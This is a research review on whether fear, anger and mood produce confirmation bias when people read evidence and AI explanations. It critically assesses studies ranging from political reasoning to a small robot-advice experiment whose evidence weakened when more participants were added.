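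Dibbets and Meesters (2020), in *Disconfirmation of confirmation bias*, tried to remove a bias of this kind. They showed 63 children pictures of two animals, the cuddly-looking quokka and the rather sinister-looking aye-aye. At first the children asked mostly for negative information about the aye-aye. After they read a reassuring page about it, its average scariness rating fell from 57 to 40 out of 100, and they no longer preferred negative information. They still found it scarier than the quokka, so some fear remained after the one-sided searching had stopped. The page gave them new facts, so it may have worked more by changing their beliefs than by calming them. However, every child read such a page, so there was no comparison group, and the children may simply have satisfied their curiosity about the nasty possibilities.

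If people are trying to justify a feeling, it might help to justify it for them. Patterson and colleagues cite research on people who have acted against their own standards. These people normally change their attitudes to fit what they did, but not if they have another way to restore their self-esteem. Similarly, if someone told the woman with chest pain that anyone would have panicked, she might read the explanation more impartially. The same remark would have little effect on someone who expects the pain to be dangerous.

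Designers have mostly worked on the cognitive version of confirmation bias. *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (2025) describes "cognitive forcing functions", which make users think harder, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's answer. It found no comparable methods to help emotional users understand explanations. Asking frightened users to decide first might backfire, because it would turn a passing expectation into a stated opinion.

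### Other effects that look like this bias

The doctor who is 70% sure of pneumonia should multiply her odds by 4 when the AI system agrees with her and divide them by 4 when it disagrees. Suppose that anxiety makes her divide by only 2 when it disagrees, while she still multiplies by 4 when it agrees. Disagreement then lowers her odds from 7:3 to 7:6, or 54%, so she keeps her diagnosis.

Other effects of emotion can lead to a similar result. An anxious doctor may be too distracted to follow the reasons, and so halve the ratio for all advice. A gloomy mood may raise her estimate of pneumonia, the more serious illness, to 85% before she sees any advice, even if she then weighs the advice correctly. Or she may feel so unsure of herself that she defers to the system and doubles both ratios to 8.

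| Reader | Confidence before the advice | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70% | 90% | 37% |
| Biased against contrary advice | 70% | 90% | 54% |
| Distracted | 70% | 82% | 54% |
| In a gloomy mood | 85% | 96% | 59% |
| Deferential | 70% | 95% | 23% |

After a disagreement, the biased, distracted and gloomy doctors all still favour pneumonia, so one contrary case isn't enough to identify the bias. The biased and distracted doctors end up at the same figure and can be told apart only by how they respond to agreement.

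Gloom is the easiest of these to mistake for confirmation bias. If researchers asked the gloomy doctor for her opinion before her mood changed, they would record 70% and assume she still held that view when she saw the advice. They would then calculate that she had treated contrary advice as if its ratio were 1.6 and supporting advice as if it were 9.7. She would seem severely biased in both directions, although she had weighed the advice correctly. It helps to also study people who expect good news, because gloom should make them doubt that expectation, whereas an emotion that strengthens existing beliefs should make them surer of it.

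Dislike of AI can produce the same results as distraction, because a doctor who distrusts machines may also discount all of the system's output. Asking her what was in the explanation would reveal distraction but not distrust. To detect distrust, researchers could present the same advice as coming from a human colleague and see whether she gives it more weight.

Analysts can also create a false sign of bias by comparing percentages. When distracted, the doctor discounts agreeing and contrary advice equally. But distraction lowers her confidence by 8 points after agreement and raises it by 17 points after disagreement, so it seems to affect contrary advice about twice as much. The changes differ because 90% is close to the top of the scale. Comparing odds avoids the problem.

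Memory tests have a similar weakness, because fear can increase the mistakes that look like confirmation bias merely by weakening memory. Suppose a reader sees an explanation with ten reasons, five that match what he expects and five that don't. He forgets one of each kind when calm and two of each when frightened, and fills every gap with what he would have expected. His guesses are wrong only for the reasons that didn't match, so he makes one mistake when calm and two when frightened. Researchers can reduce this problem by offering "I don't remember" as an answer, or by asking what each reason means while it is still on the screen.

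### The minimum test

An experiment on emotion-induced confirmation bias has to vary both emotion and whether the advice agrees with what the person already thinks. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compare advice that confirms users' first assumptions with advice that contradicts them, but do not vary emotion. A fuller design would randomly assign people to a frightened or neutral state, and then to congruent or contrary advice of the same quality. If fear strengthens the bias, frightened people should give contrary advice less weight than neutral people do, without a matching drop for congruent advice. They could also show the bias by giving congruent advice too much weight. Either way, the experiment has to test whether the gap in weight between congruent and contrary advice is larger for frightened people than for neutral people, which generally takes many more participants than detecting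 a simple difference between two groups.

Researchers also need to ask people what they expect before showing them the advice, ideally once before the emotion induction and once after it. If the second answer is gloomier than the first, fear has produced at least part of the expectation. If the answers are the same but frightened people then resist contrary advice more than neutral people do, fear has made them defend their existing beliefs more strongly. People who are asked twice may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, so researchers can put the second question to only a random part of each group.

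Asking people what they hope for is also useful. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the quality of a made-up study. Participants' beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias.

The neutral group is needed to show which emotion made the difference. Richter and colleagues compared only fear and happiness, and a gap between frightened and happy readers could mean that fear creates a bias, that happiness reduces one, or that each emotion biases reading in a different way. The neutral group should do an equally demanding task, such as recalling an ordinary trip to the shops, so that the groups differ in emotion but not in effort.

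The method used to induce an emotion must not also change the evidence people have. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that common experiments on political bias change other things along with people's motives, so they can't show that the motives affected people's reasoning. Researchers would make the same mistake if they frightened people by telling them that their risk of heart disease was high, because this also gives them evidence about their health. Asking people to recall a frightening dog or a car accident is safer, since the memory has nothing to do with the heart.

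An unrelated memory is no use for testing the proposal by Patterson and colleagues, though, because a list of heart risks can't justify a fear of dogs. Participants must have feelings about what the explanation covers. An experimenter could have Paolo insult some of them before he goes to get the car, but the insult would also be evidence that he is inconsiderate.

A design from research on political beliefs could make the test more precise. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes an experiment by Thaler that removes the effect of expectations. Participants name a figure that they think the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and are then told that the truth is higher or lower. Their expectations give them no reason to trust one message more than the other. To test AI advice, frightened and neutral people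 would name such a figure for their own risk of heart disease, and the system would tell them that the real risk is higher or lower. If frightened people trusted "higher" more than "lower", and neutral people didn't, a gloomier starting estimate couldn't explain the difference.

Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a ballot proposal, and varied whether they learned their side before or after reading about it. This order shouldn't affect the final beliefs of someone who follows Bayes' rule. Among people who learned their side after reading, the group arguing in favour was about 7% likelier to express an intention to vote yes than the group arguing the opposite side. Among people who learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side seems to have affected how they took in the information.

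Researchers could frighten some people just before they read an AI explanation and others just afterwards. Fear should have a larger effect before reading if it distorts how people read the explanation, and at least as large an effect after reading if it only changes how they answer. But an induced feeling may wear off within minutes, so people frightened before reading may be calmer by the time they answer. The researchers would therefore have to measure fear both during the reading and at the end.

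## How feelings could bias the reading of evidence

Psychologists have proposed several ways feelings could change how people read evidence, but few of these theories mention expectations. Some predict, for instance, that fear will make an explanation seem gloomier or harder to take in. These effects are confirmation bias only if they also move readers toward what they already expected.

### Feelings as information

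In 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it. This shortcut is sensible when the thing itself caused the feeling. But people aren't very good at telling where a feeling came from, so they can mistake a bad mood left over from an argument at breakfast for a reaction to what they are judging.

In their best-known experiment, Schwarz and Clore telephoned students on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The students were more satisfied on sunny days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer began by asking about the weather, apparently because the students then realised why they felt low and stopped treating the feeling as a sign that their lives were going badly. The finding may not be reliable, however, because Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless later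 found almost no link between weather and life satisfaction in surveys of more than a million Americans.

Halko, Halonen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sad but true*, a study of emotion and trust, that people can be expected to rely on their feelings most when they are uncertain. Someone reading about his risk of heart disease is often uncertain. The man with the health app feels uneasy when he reads the line about his cholesterol, and he takes the unease as a sign that something is wrong with the result.

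How he interprets his unease depends on the question he has in mind. If he is wondering how bad his heart is, the list will seem worse than it is. If he is wondering whether to trust the app, the same unease may make him doubt everything on the screen, including the bad news. The theory predicts confirmation bias only when the feeling supports what the reader already expects. It also predicts that the effect will disappear if he remembers, before reading, that he is worried about his job.

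Researchers in this tradition later added that moods affect how carefully people think. People in a good mood take it as a sign that all is well and rely on what they already know, while people in a low mood take it as a sign of a problem and look at the details. Herbert Bless and colleagues (1996) put people in a happy or sad mood and played them a story about a familiar event, such as going out to dinner. Happy listeners were more likely to "recognise" typical details that the story had not included.

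The happy listeners filled gaps with what they expected, which resembles the man's mistake about his cholesterol. If the same thing happens with AI explanations, cheerful readers could show more confirmation bias than gloomy ones.

### Fear, anger and certainty

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2000 that each emotion makes people see a situation in a particular way, and that they then see other matters the same way. Frightened people see events as uncertain and beyond their control. Angry people feel sure of what happened and who is to blame, and able to do something about it. Fear and anger should therefore have opposite effects on how people judge risk.

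Lerner and colleagues tested how fear and anger affect estimates of risk in a study of almost a thousand Americans a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They asked some people to think and write about what frightened them about the attacks, and others about what made them angry. The frightened group gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry group did, even for ordinary risks such as catching flu.

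A frightened reader of an AI explanation should thus think his risk is higher than the reasons given justify, but he should also feel less sure of his own opinions. His sense of risk would support an expectation of bad news, while his self-doubt would make him readier to give it up. An angry reader should feel sure that he is right and see little need to check. If he believes his diet has protected him and the app leaves diet out, he will conclude that the app is wrong. On this theory, anger is more likely than fear to cause confirmation bias.

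### Mood and memory

Gordon Bower proposed in 1981 that memory works like a network in which each emotion is linked to the events that accompanied it. Sadness makes other sad things easier to remember and sad material easier to take in, because the reader has more to connect that material to.

Bower and his colleagues hypnotised people into a happy or sad mood and gave them a story about two men playing tennis. Everything was going well for one of the men and badly for the other. The next day, people who had been happy while reading remembered more about the happy man, and those who had been sad remembered more about the sad one. Everyone was in a neutral mood by then, so the earlier moods must have affected what people took in while reading. But the hypnotised volunteers may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find. Bower also later failed to replicate a related result, that people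 remember things better when they are in the same mood as when they learned them.

A gloomy reader of the heart-risk list will probably dwell on his blood pressure and his father's heart attack, which might remind him of an uncle's stroke, and he will probably remember these items best a few days later. This doesn't quite explain the mistake about cholesterol. If he remembered bad news better than good, he would probably have forgotten that cholesterol was on the list, but he remembered it and got the direction wrong.

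### Rejecting information to relieve discomfort

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and try to reduce the discomfort, for example by rejecting whatever caused the conflict. Dickinson accordingly describes confirmation bias as a way of regulating emotion, because avoiding or dismissing opposing views spares people some unpleasant feelings.

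Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The researchers told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Students who got the bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

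Most of the students probably both hoped and expected to be healthy, so we can't tell from the experiment which made them doubt the result. If the man with the app reads to feel better, he should find reasons to discount his blood pressure and his father's heart attack, which would go against his expectation. Interpreting normal cholesterol as bad news would make him feel worse, so this theory can't easily explain that mistake.

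### Arousal and attention

In 1959, James Easterbrook argued that people use fewer cues as they become more aroused, and that they stop using the peripheral ones first. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues (1987) showed people slides of a customer at a restaurant till who was holding either a gun or a cheque, and tracked their eye movements. People looked at the gun more often and for longer than at the cheque, and those who saw the gun remembered the customer less well. A gun in a restaurant is also surprising, so arousal may not be the only reason people looked at it more.

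A highly aroused reader might take in only two or three of the ten reasons in an AI explanation, which would leave him with a poorer understanding but not necessarily a biased one. Mara Mather and Matthew Sutherland (2011) suggest that arousal strengthens whatever already has priority in a person's mind and weakens the rest. If the reader is looking for cholesterol among the reasons because he has worried about it for years, arousal could make him fix on it even more. But if the app puts blood pressure at the top in large red letters, arousal could make him fix on that.

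### Which theories predict confirmation bias

On most of these theories, fear pulls readers toward bad news or away from it, whatever they expected beforehand. The same fear can therefore strengthen one person's expectation and weaken another's:

| Theory | What fear does | Reader who expected bad news | Reader who expected good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings as information | The reasons seem worse than they are | Expectation grows stronger | Expectation grows weaker |
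| Fear carries uncertainty | The risk seems higher, and readers trust their own views less | Could go either way | Expectation grows weaker |
| Mood and memory | Bad news is easier to take in and remember | Expectation grows stronger | Expectation grows weaker |
| Relief from discomfort | Bad news seems less believable | Expectation grows weaker | Expectation grows stronger |
| Narrowed attention | Readers take in fewer reasons | Depends on which reasons stand out | Depends on which reasons stand out |

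Fear should increase confirmation bias mainly in people who were already pessimistic. None of the five theories predicts that fear will strengthen every reader's expectation. The closest predictions are that anger makes people certain and that a good mood makes them rely on what they already know.

In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013), people who scored highest on cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it, were the most likely to reason in favour of their own political side. This suggests that, at least in politics, emotion does not cause confirmation bias by making people think less. Finding fault with an unwelcome argument takes effort, and a reader who is too upset to concentrate may not manage it. An emotion that makes thinking shallower could even reduce the bias.

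### Bad moods and political arguments

In *Political ideology, emotion response, and confirmation bias*, Dickinson (2025) reports two studies with over 900 people that tested whether negative emotion strengthens confirmation bias. Dickinson preregistered both studies, publishing the predictions and planned analyses before collecting data. The article concludes that the evidence generally supports the idea "with some exceptions". An earlier version, a 2022 working paper, gives the results for each task, and the exceptions are substantial.

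In one task from the first study, participants read three arguments for gun rights and three for gun control. They rated how strong each argument was, regardless of whether they agreed with it, and reported their mood. Among people with similar politics, those who reacted more negatively to the gun-rights arguments rated them weaker. Liberals and conservatives also differed more in their ratings when their emotional reactions were stronger.

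This is the clearest support for the hypothesis, but people's judgments of the arguments may have caused their moods. Someone who notices a flaw in an argument for gun control may be annoyed by it, and would then report a bad mood and give a low rating even though the mood didn't bias the rating.

The task on twelve political issues gave mixed results. People who started the survey in a worse mood resisted contrary statements more when they rated how serious a problem was. But their starting mood made no significant difference when they rated how much money and staff the government should devote to it. When Dickinson used people's moods after each statement, neither rating consistently supported a link between worse mood and greater resistance.

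Mood at the start of the survey is the more useful measure, because the statements can't have caused it. However, liberals began that survey, in September 2020, in a worse mood than conservatives, so some of the apparent effect of mood could be a difference between the two groups.

Participants in the second study knew how reliable the evidence was, which avoids a problem with most experiments on confirmation bias. The 503 participants, 193 of whom had also taken part in the first study, estimated the probability that each of four political statements was true. They then saw four signals for each statement, one at a time, each either "true" or "false" and correct 75% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% should move to 75% or 25% after one signal, whatever their politics.

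Participants moved less than that in both directions and gave extra weight to signals that suited their politics. Dickinson had predicted that a bad mood would make this bias worse, but the extra weight appeared only among people who felt relatively good after reading the statement. Among returning participants, by contrast, those in a bad mood gave contrary signals less weight, as predicted, and good moods had no reliable effect. In a further analysis that split participants by sex, mood mattered mainly for women.

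Dickinson counts this as qualified support. But if the hypothesis counts as supported either when a good mood raises the weight of welcome signals or when a bad mood lowers the weight of unwelcome ones, it is more likely to appear supported by chance. The two groups of participants differed in which effect they showed, so chance is a serious possibility.

People's moods also fit the theory of discomfort only partly. They felt worse when they first read a statement that went against their politics. But signals that the statement was true mostly didn't make them feel worse still, although these were the signals they supposedly had a reason to resist. Dickinson suggests that the statement had already lowered their mood as far as it would go.

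### Facial expressions and trust

Halko and colleagues measured emotions during reading by recording 62 people in a Finnish laboratory as each read 32 short statements about divisive topics such as immigration, taxes and climate policy. Some statements were true and some false, and some favoured conservatives while others favoured liberals. Each statement stayed on the screen for ten seconds, and participants then rated how trustworthy it was from 0 to 100.

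Software scored participants' faces for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The researchers compared the first five seconds of reading with the few seconds before it, so that a person who always looks stern would not be scored as angry. They also measured heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal.

Participants trusted true statements more than false ones, with average ratings of 57 and 45. For every ten points higher they scored on a 100-point scale of conservatism, their trust in statements on the conservative side rose by about four points relative to liberal ones. The more liberal participants showed no consistent bias.

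When anger or sadness rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), trust was slightly higher, by 1 to 1.5 points. But this applied to statements from both sides, so neither emotion detectably strengthened confirmation bias. The software may also have misclassified some expressions, since people often frown when they concentrate. A reader who concentrates on a statement may have other reasons to trust it.

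Joy was associated with less confirmation bias. For each one-point rise in the joy score, the link between conservatism and trust in conservative statements was about 5% weaker. Halko and colleagues suggest that joy makes people less defensive, but people also smile at claims they find ridiculous. If joy were associated with less trust in conservative statements among participants of all political views, the result would be much the same, but the researchers did not estimate this separately.

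The associations were larger among the most conservative quarter of participants. In this group, a typical rise in fear went with about four points less trust, and a typical rise in contempt went with nearly ten points more. The extra trust was mainly in liberal statements, which is surprising for conservatives feeling contempt. With only 16 people in the group and several emotions to test, some odd results are likely to arise by chance.

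Halko and colleagues also tested whether emotional reactions help predict which statements a person will trust. They built a statistical model that used only whether the statement was true, which side it favoured and how conservative the reader was. For a pair of trust ratings, one above 50 and one at or below 50, the model identified the higher one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the facial and physiological measures did not improve the predictions, which were then right 59% of the time.

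### Do people reject facts to feel better?

If people reject unwelcome facts to relieve discomfort, people who deal with discomfort in other ways should have less need to reject them. Kiil (2025), in *Motivated Political Reasoning*, tested this idea in three surveys with a total of 4,186 people in Denmark, using claims about immigration.

Kiil studied two habits, emotional acceptance and cognitive reappraisal. Emotional acceptance means noticing an unpleasant feeling without trying to change or escape it. People who do this should be able to believe an unwelcome fact and tolerate the feeling it causes. Cognitive reappraisal means thinking about a situation differently to change how you feel about it. Explaining away an unwelcome fact would be one way to do that, so people who often use reappraisal should show more bias.

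In the first survey, people judged politicians' claims. Belief was 31 percentage points higher for claims that suited their views on immigration than for claims that didn't. The gap was just as large among people who were good at accepting their emotions as among everyone else.

People may have had good reason to doubt the politicians, so the second survey used only true facts and attributed them to Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. Everyone saw only facts that went against their views. People at the top of the acceptance scale believed the facts about 12 percentage points more than people at the bottom, as the theory predicts. Petrova's (2026) report for the news site PsyPost, *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, doesn't mention this result and gives the impression that all the evidence went the other way.

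In an experiment within the second survey, half the participants listened to a three-and-a-half-minute recording that guided them to find an unpleasant sensation in their body and stop struggling against it. The others listened to a recording that let their minds wander. The guided exercise raised acceptance by about 6 percentage points but had no detectable effect on whether people believed the next two unwelcome facts.

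The third survey used both welcome and unwelcome facts, from either politicians or Statistics Denmark. Acceptance again made no difference to the gap, so its apparent benefit in the second survey may have been a fluke. People who often used reappraisal had a gap about 7 or 8 percentage points smaller than people who seldom did, the opposite of what Kiil had predicted.

The prediction about reappraisal was open to question from the start. Dickinson used the same questionnaire and predicted the opposite, that people who reappraise would be less biased because negative moods would affect them less. That prediction also failed. Reappraisal could plausibly increase or reduce bias, since a voter can tell herself that an unwelcome statistic is wrong, or that it is right but no threat to her values. Her score on a questionnaire about habits doesn't show which she did.

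The recording provides better evidence, because Kiil assigned people to it at random. But its effect on acceptance was small, and nobody checked whether people felt less discomfort about the facts. People may also relieve discomfort by accepting a fact but deciding that it doesn't matter much, which a question about belief wouldn't detect. The surveys make it less likely that discomfort is the main reason for bias about immigration in Denmark, but Kiil doesn't claim to have refuted the theory in general.

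### When anxiety makes people more open

Some researchers have found that anxiety reduces confirmation bias. Michael MacKuen and colleagues (2010) gave people political news stories that provoked different emotions and let them choose what else to read. Anxious people were more willing to look at opposing views and to compromise, while angry people kept to their own side. Elizabeth Suhay and Cengiz Erisen (2018) likewise found that anger, but not anxiety, helped explain why people judged opposing arguments harshly.

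Both results fit the idea that anger makes people certain and fear makes them uncertain. But an infuriating news story contains different facts from a worrying one, so the facts may explain some of the difference in MacKuen's experiment. And in the gun control task, a reader may be angry because the argument is poor.

Neil Garrett and colleagues (2018) studied threat more directly. They told some people that they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic in front of judges, and gave others an easier task. Participants estimated their chances of unpleasant events such as a burglary, learned how common each event is, and estimated again. The relaxed group changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. The threatened group responded more to bad news than the relaxed group did, which removed this difference. The researchers also found that firefighters responded more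 to bad news when they felt more anxious.

Paying more attention to bad news reduces confirmation bias in someone who expects good news, but the man with the app already expects bad news. If anxiety makes him take more notice of his blood pressure and his father's heart attack, it will strengthen his expectation, and he may end up more pessimistic than the list justifies. The experiment by Garrett and colleagues is therefore consistent with the proposal that fear can cause confirmation bias, but it suggests that fear has opposite effects on optimists and pessimists.

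It is less clear whether anxious people become more open to contrary views in general or only to bad news. A researcher could test this by giving anxious pessimists good news. If the openness is general, an anxious man who expects high cholesterol should be more willing to believe an app's report that his level is normal.

### From political statements to AI explanations

Political beliefs are often part of who people are. A conservative who changes her mind about gun control may have to disagree with her friends and family. Few patients face that pressure over a belief about cholesterol, so they have less to defend than voters do, and an unwelcome AI explanation may make them less angry than the political studies suggest. Those studies may be a better guide to how doctors react when an AI system contradicts their diagnoses, since their professional judgment is part of who they are.

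The studies also provide little evidence about incidental emotion. Halko and colleagues measured reactions to the statements, and most of the moods Dickinson analysed were also reactions to the material. Neither randomly assigned people to moods before they read anything, and the recording in Kiil's experiment was meant to change how people handled their feelings. None of the three can show how someone frightened by an unrelated event reads an AI explanation. The older theories of mood and judgment cover such cases, but the experiments behind them mostly used simple judgments or stories.

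The political studies didn't test whether participants understood what they read either. Participants rated how strong, trustworthy or true the material was, or gave their opinions after reading it. If someone in the Finnish laboratory had misread a statement about immigration, the researchers would have seen only a trust rating. These studies are more relevant to whether people accept AI advice than to whether they understand the reasons given for it.

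A neutral source doesn't seem enough to prevent bias. People in Denmark with strong views on immigration were much less likely than moderates to believe unwelcome facts from the national statistics office. Users could similarly resist unwelcome facts from an AI system they regard as impartial, although they may know less about its accuracy and have better reason to doubt it.

The task from Dickinson's second study would be easy to adapt to AI advice. Predictions from an AI system that users know is right 75% of the time are much like signals with that accuracy. Researchers could frighten or anger people before showing them the predictions, then compare their responses with Bayes' rule. By also listing reasons for each prediction and asking people what those reasons were, researchers could find out whether emotion changes how people read the explanation or only how much they trust the result.

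## The experiment on fear, happiness and AI explanations

The name "emotion-induced confirmation bias" comes from a small experiment in which frightened people accepted a mistake in an AI explanation more often than happy people did. Richter, Schütze and colleagues at Bielefeld University in Germany first reported the experiment in a preprint in May 2025. In October 2025 they presented a version with more participants at a workshop, under the title *Influence of prior and task-generated emotions on XAI explanation retention and understanding*.

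The preprint's abstract suggests that emotions that arose before the task may affect understanding "in the sense of an emotion-induced confirmation bias". The workshop paper's abstract doesn't use the term, and reports that these emotions had no effect on understanding unless something else aroused people during the explanation.

### What the participants did

Participants first answered about ten questions on topics such as their sex, health, political orientation, life satisfaction and attitude to the future. The virtual robot Flobi used the answers to estimate their appetite for risk. Flobi's "AI" was a simple points system, which *Humans in XAI* (Lammert, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail. The questions came from a large German household survey, and an answer scored a point if it fell on the side of the survey's median answer that earlier research had linked to taking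 risks.

Participants were then randomly assigned to recall a frightening or a happy event. After a short relaxation phase, they spent five minutes recalling the event and rated how pleasant their feelings were and how aroused they felt.

Next, they learned the rules of a lottery and chose how much risk to take. Flobi recommended a level of risk to suit their score and explained the features one at a time, aloud and with arrows. Participants then chose again and could keep their first choice.

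At the end, participants named aloud all the features they could remember, which Richter and colleagues call retention. They then saw the features one by one and sorted each by whether it had raised or lowered Flobi's estimate in their own case. The researchers counted a feature as understood if the participant's answer matched what Flobi had said. According to the workshop paper, participants could also say that they didn't remember, but the preprint mentions only the two directions.

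This sorting test came after the second lottery choice, so it measured memory as well as understanding. Someone who understood every reason but forgot half of them a few minutes later would score poorly.

### The lottery

The economists Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, designed the lottery to measure how much people dislike risk. It consists of ten choices between a safe option, which pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Some of the ten choices show how the average winnings change:

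| Chance of the higher prize | Average from the safe option | Average from the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about average winnings will choose the safe option four times and then switch to the risky one. Cautious people switch later, and people who enjoy risk switch earlier. About two-thirds of Holt and Laury's participants chose the safe option more than four times. The German researchers found that the usual table can confuse people, so in *Humans in XAI* they drew the lotteries as urns of coloured balls and asked participants to mark where they would switch. Prizes ranged from 0.10 to 3.85 euros.

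This lottery has no correct answer, because the best choice depends on a person's taste for risk. A participant who rejected Flobi's advice may have known her own taste better than a points system could capture it. It would therefore be harder to calculate how much weight the advice deserved than it is for a medical system that is right 80% of the time. Neither version of the study reports what people chose in the lottery, so the published results cover only what they remembered and understood.

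### A programming error

The idea of the bias came from a programming error that made Flobi give most participants the wrong explanation for one feature, their attitude to the future. An arrow can point only two ways, so the faulty explanation presumably reversed the effect. Flobi would have told some people that their attitude had raised the estimate when it had actually lowered it.

In the preprint, 80% of the frightened participants later gave the same answer as Flobi for this feature, compared with 44% of the happy ones. Richter and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because they would have expected fear to make people suspicious and more inclined to check what Flobi said.

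They suggest that the happy participants may have remembered their own questionnaire answers better. But with two possible answers, guessing would match Flobi about half the time, and 44% of nine people is four, so the happy group may not have remembered anything about this feature.

Richter and colleagues also suggest that emotion may have changed people's answers in two ways. Participants had described their attitude to the future before the emotion induction. A woman who had called herself confident might, once frightened, remember having been unsure. Her fear might also change what she thinks such an attitude implies. According to Richter and colleagues, research shows that people who feel uncertain about the future tend to take more risks. A frightened person may believe the opposite because she feels cautious herself, while a happy person may feel bold and judge the feature accordingly.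 The researchers write that this "might be seen as some kind of confirmation bias or transfer".

The two effects don't always lead to the same answer. Suppose a frightened woman has forgotten what Flobi said and works out her answer from what she remembers about herself and what she thinks uncertainty does to people:

| What she said at the start | Flobi's mistaken explanation | Fear changes only her memory of herself | Fear changes only her view of uncertainty | Fear changes both |
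|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Raised the estimate | "Raised" (agrees) | "Raised" (agrees) | "Lowered" (disagrees) |
| Uncertain | Lowered the estimate | "Raised" (disagrees) | "Lowered" (agrees) | "Lowered" (agrees) |

A false memory could explain agreement with Flobi only among people who had started out confident, and for them the two effects would cancel out if both occurred. Neither version of the study reports how many participants had said they were confident, so the 80% figure can't show which effect occurred, if either did.

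There is also some reason to doubt that the frightened participants felt cautious. Schütze, Lammert and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional Debiasing Explanations for Decisions in HCI*, had used the same kind of lottery with people they made happy or anxious. The trend in risk-taking went against Lerner and Keltner's theory, which predicts that fear makes people avoid risk. Richter and colleagues could check this with their own data, because their participants made their first lottery choice straight after the emotion induction.

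### From 24 participants to 43

The evidence for an effect of the induced emotions became weaker when the researchers added participants:

| | Preprint, May 2025 | Workshop paper, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 24 (15 fear, 9 happiness) | 43 (20 fear, 23 happiness) |
| Did understanding differ between the emotion groups? | p = .074 | p = .171 |
| Did that difference vary from feature to feature? | p = .111 | p = .507 |
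| Frightened people who agreed with the faulty explanation | 80% | 80% |
| Happy people who agreed with it | 44% | 57% |

A p value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if emotion made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below .05, and none of these four values is. Richter and colleagues based the proposed bias on a single feature, so the most important row is the one on whether the difference varied between features. In the larger sample, p for that test was .507, which gives no sign that emotion affected some features more than others.

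The workshop paper is not an independent replication. Forty-nine people took part, and the researchers excluded six because of missing data. The remaining 43 probably include many or all of the original 24. Both versions use a graph from "participant 25" to illustrate the measurement of arousal.

If all 24 are among the 43, the later version added only five frightened people and 14 happy ones. Going by the percentages, four of those five (80%) and nine of the 14 (64%) agreed with Flobi's mistake. If the five had agreed at the same rate as the 14, about three of them would have, only one fewer.

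Neither version includes a statistical test for the faulty feature alone. A rough calculation for this report, applying Fisher's exact test to the published percentages, gives p values of about .10 for the preprint and .12 for the workshop paper. These are the probabilities that chance alone would divide the answers at least this unevenly between the groups. The calculation includes every participant, although the error affected only most of them.

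The participants also judged ten features. If each had a 10% chance of showing such a gap by luck, and the features were independent, there would be about a 65% chance of at least one showing it. This calculation is a little harsh, since Richter and colleagues had a good reason to look at the feature that Flobi had explained wrongly. But they didn't plan the error, and they developed their explanation after seeing the answers.

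A real effect could still exist. With groups this small, the difference between 80% and 57% is compatible with anything from no effect to a gap of about 50 percentage points. Researchers would need at least 60 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 57%, and more to show that the effect was larger for some features than others.

The tests of understanding in the table also make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it was, because they treat each of the preprint's 240 answers as if it came from a different person. One attentive student could supply ten good answers, which is weaker evidence than good answers from ten people. Another analysis in the preprint allows for differences between people and for arousal during the explanation, and it gives a p value of .108 for induced emotion instead of .074.

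### How frightened and how happy the participants were

In the preprint, happy participants reported more pleasant feelings than frightened ones, with medians of about 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 5 (pleasant). In the workshop paper, both medians were 2, and the groups didn't differ significantly (p = .647). A rating of 2 is surprisingly low for people who had just spent five minutes on a happy memory. The researchers may have coded the scale differently in the two versions, which could explain the low rating but not the lack of a difference between the groups.

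The groups in the larger sample did differ in arousal (p = .028), with a median of 2 for the frightened group and 1 for the happy group on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (aroused). The experiment may therefore have compared slightly aroused people with very calm ones more than it compared frightened people with happy ones. If so, any difference in their answers is weak evidence about fear in particular, and an exciting happy memory might have had the same effect.

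The low scores also create a problem for another finding in the workshop paper. While Flobi was talking, some participants said that an explanation was wrong, objecting not only to the faulty feature but also to explanations that were correct. When participants perceived an error, the frightened group showed poorer understanding than the happy group (p = .040). Richter and colleagues suggest that fear had already raised people's arousal, and noticing an error then raised it too far for them to take in the explanation. But a group with a median rating of 2 out of 5 doesn't seem to have been close to that point, at least when it gave the rating.

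The measure of understanding is also a problem when a participant thinks Flobi is wrong. Participants had to say how each feature had affected Flobi's estimate, so the correct answer was what Flobi had said, even if it was mistaken. A participant who noticed the mistake and gave the direction she believed was true would be scored as having misunderstood. The frightened participants may have understood Flobi but disagreed with it more stubbornly.

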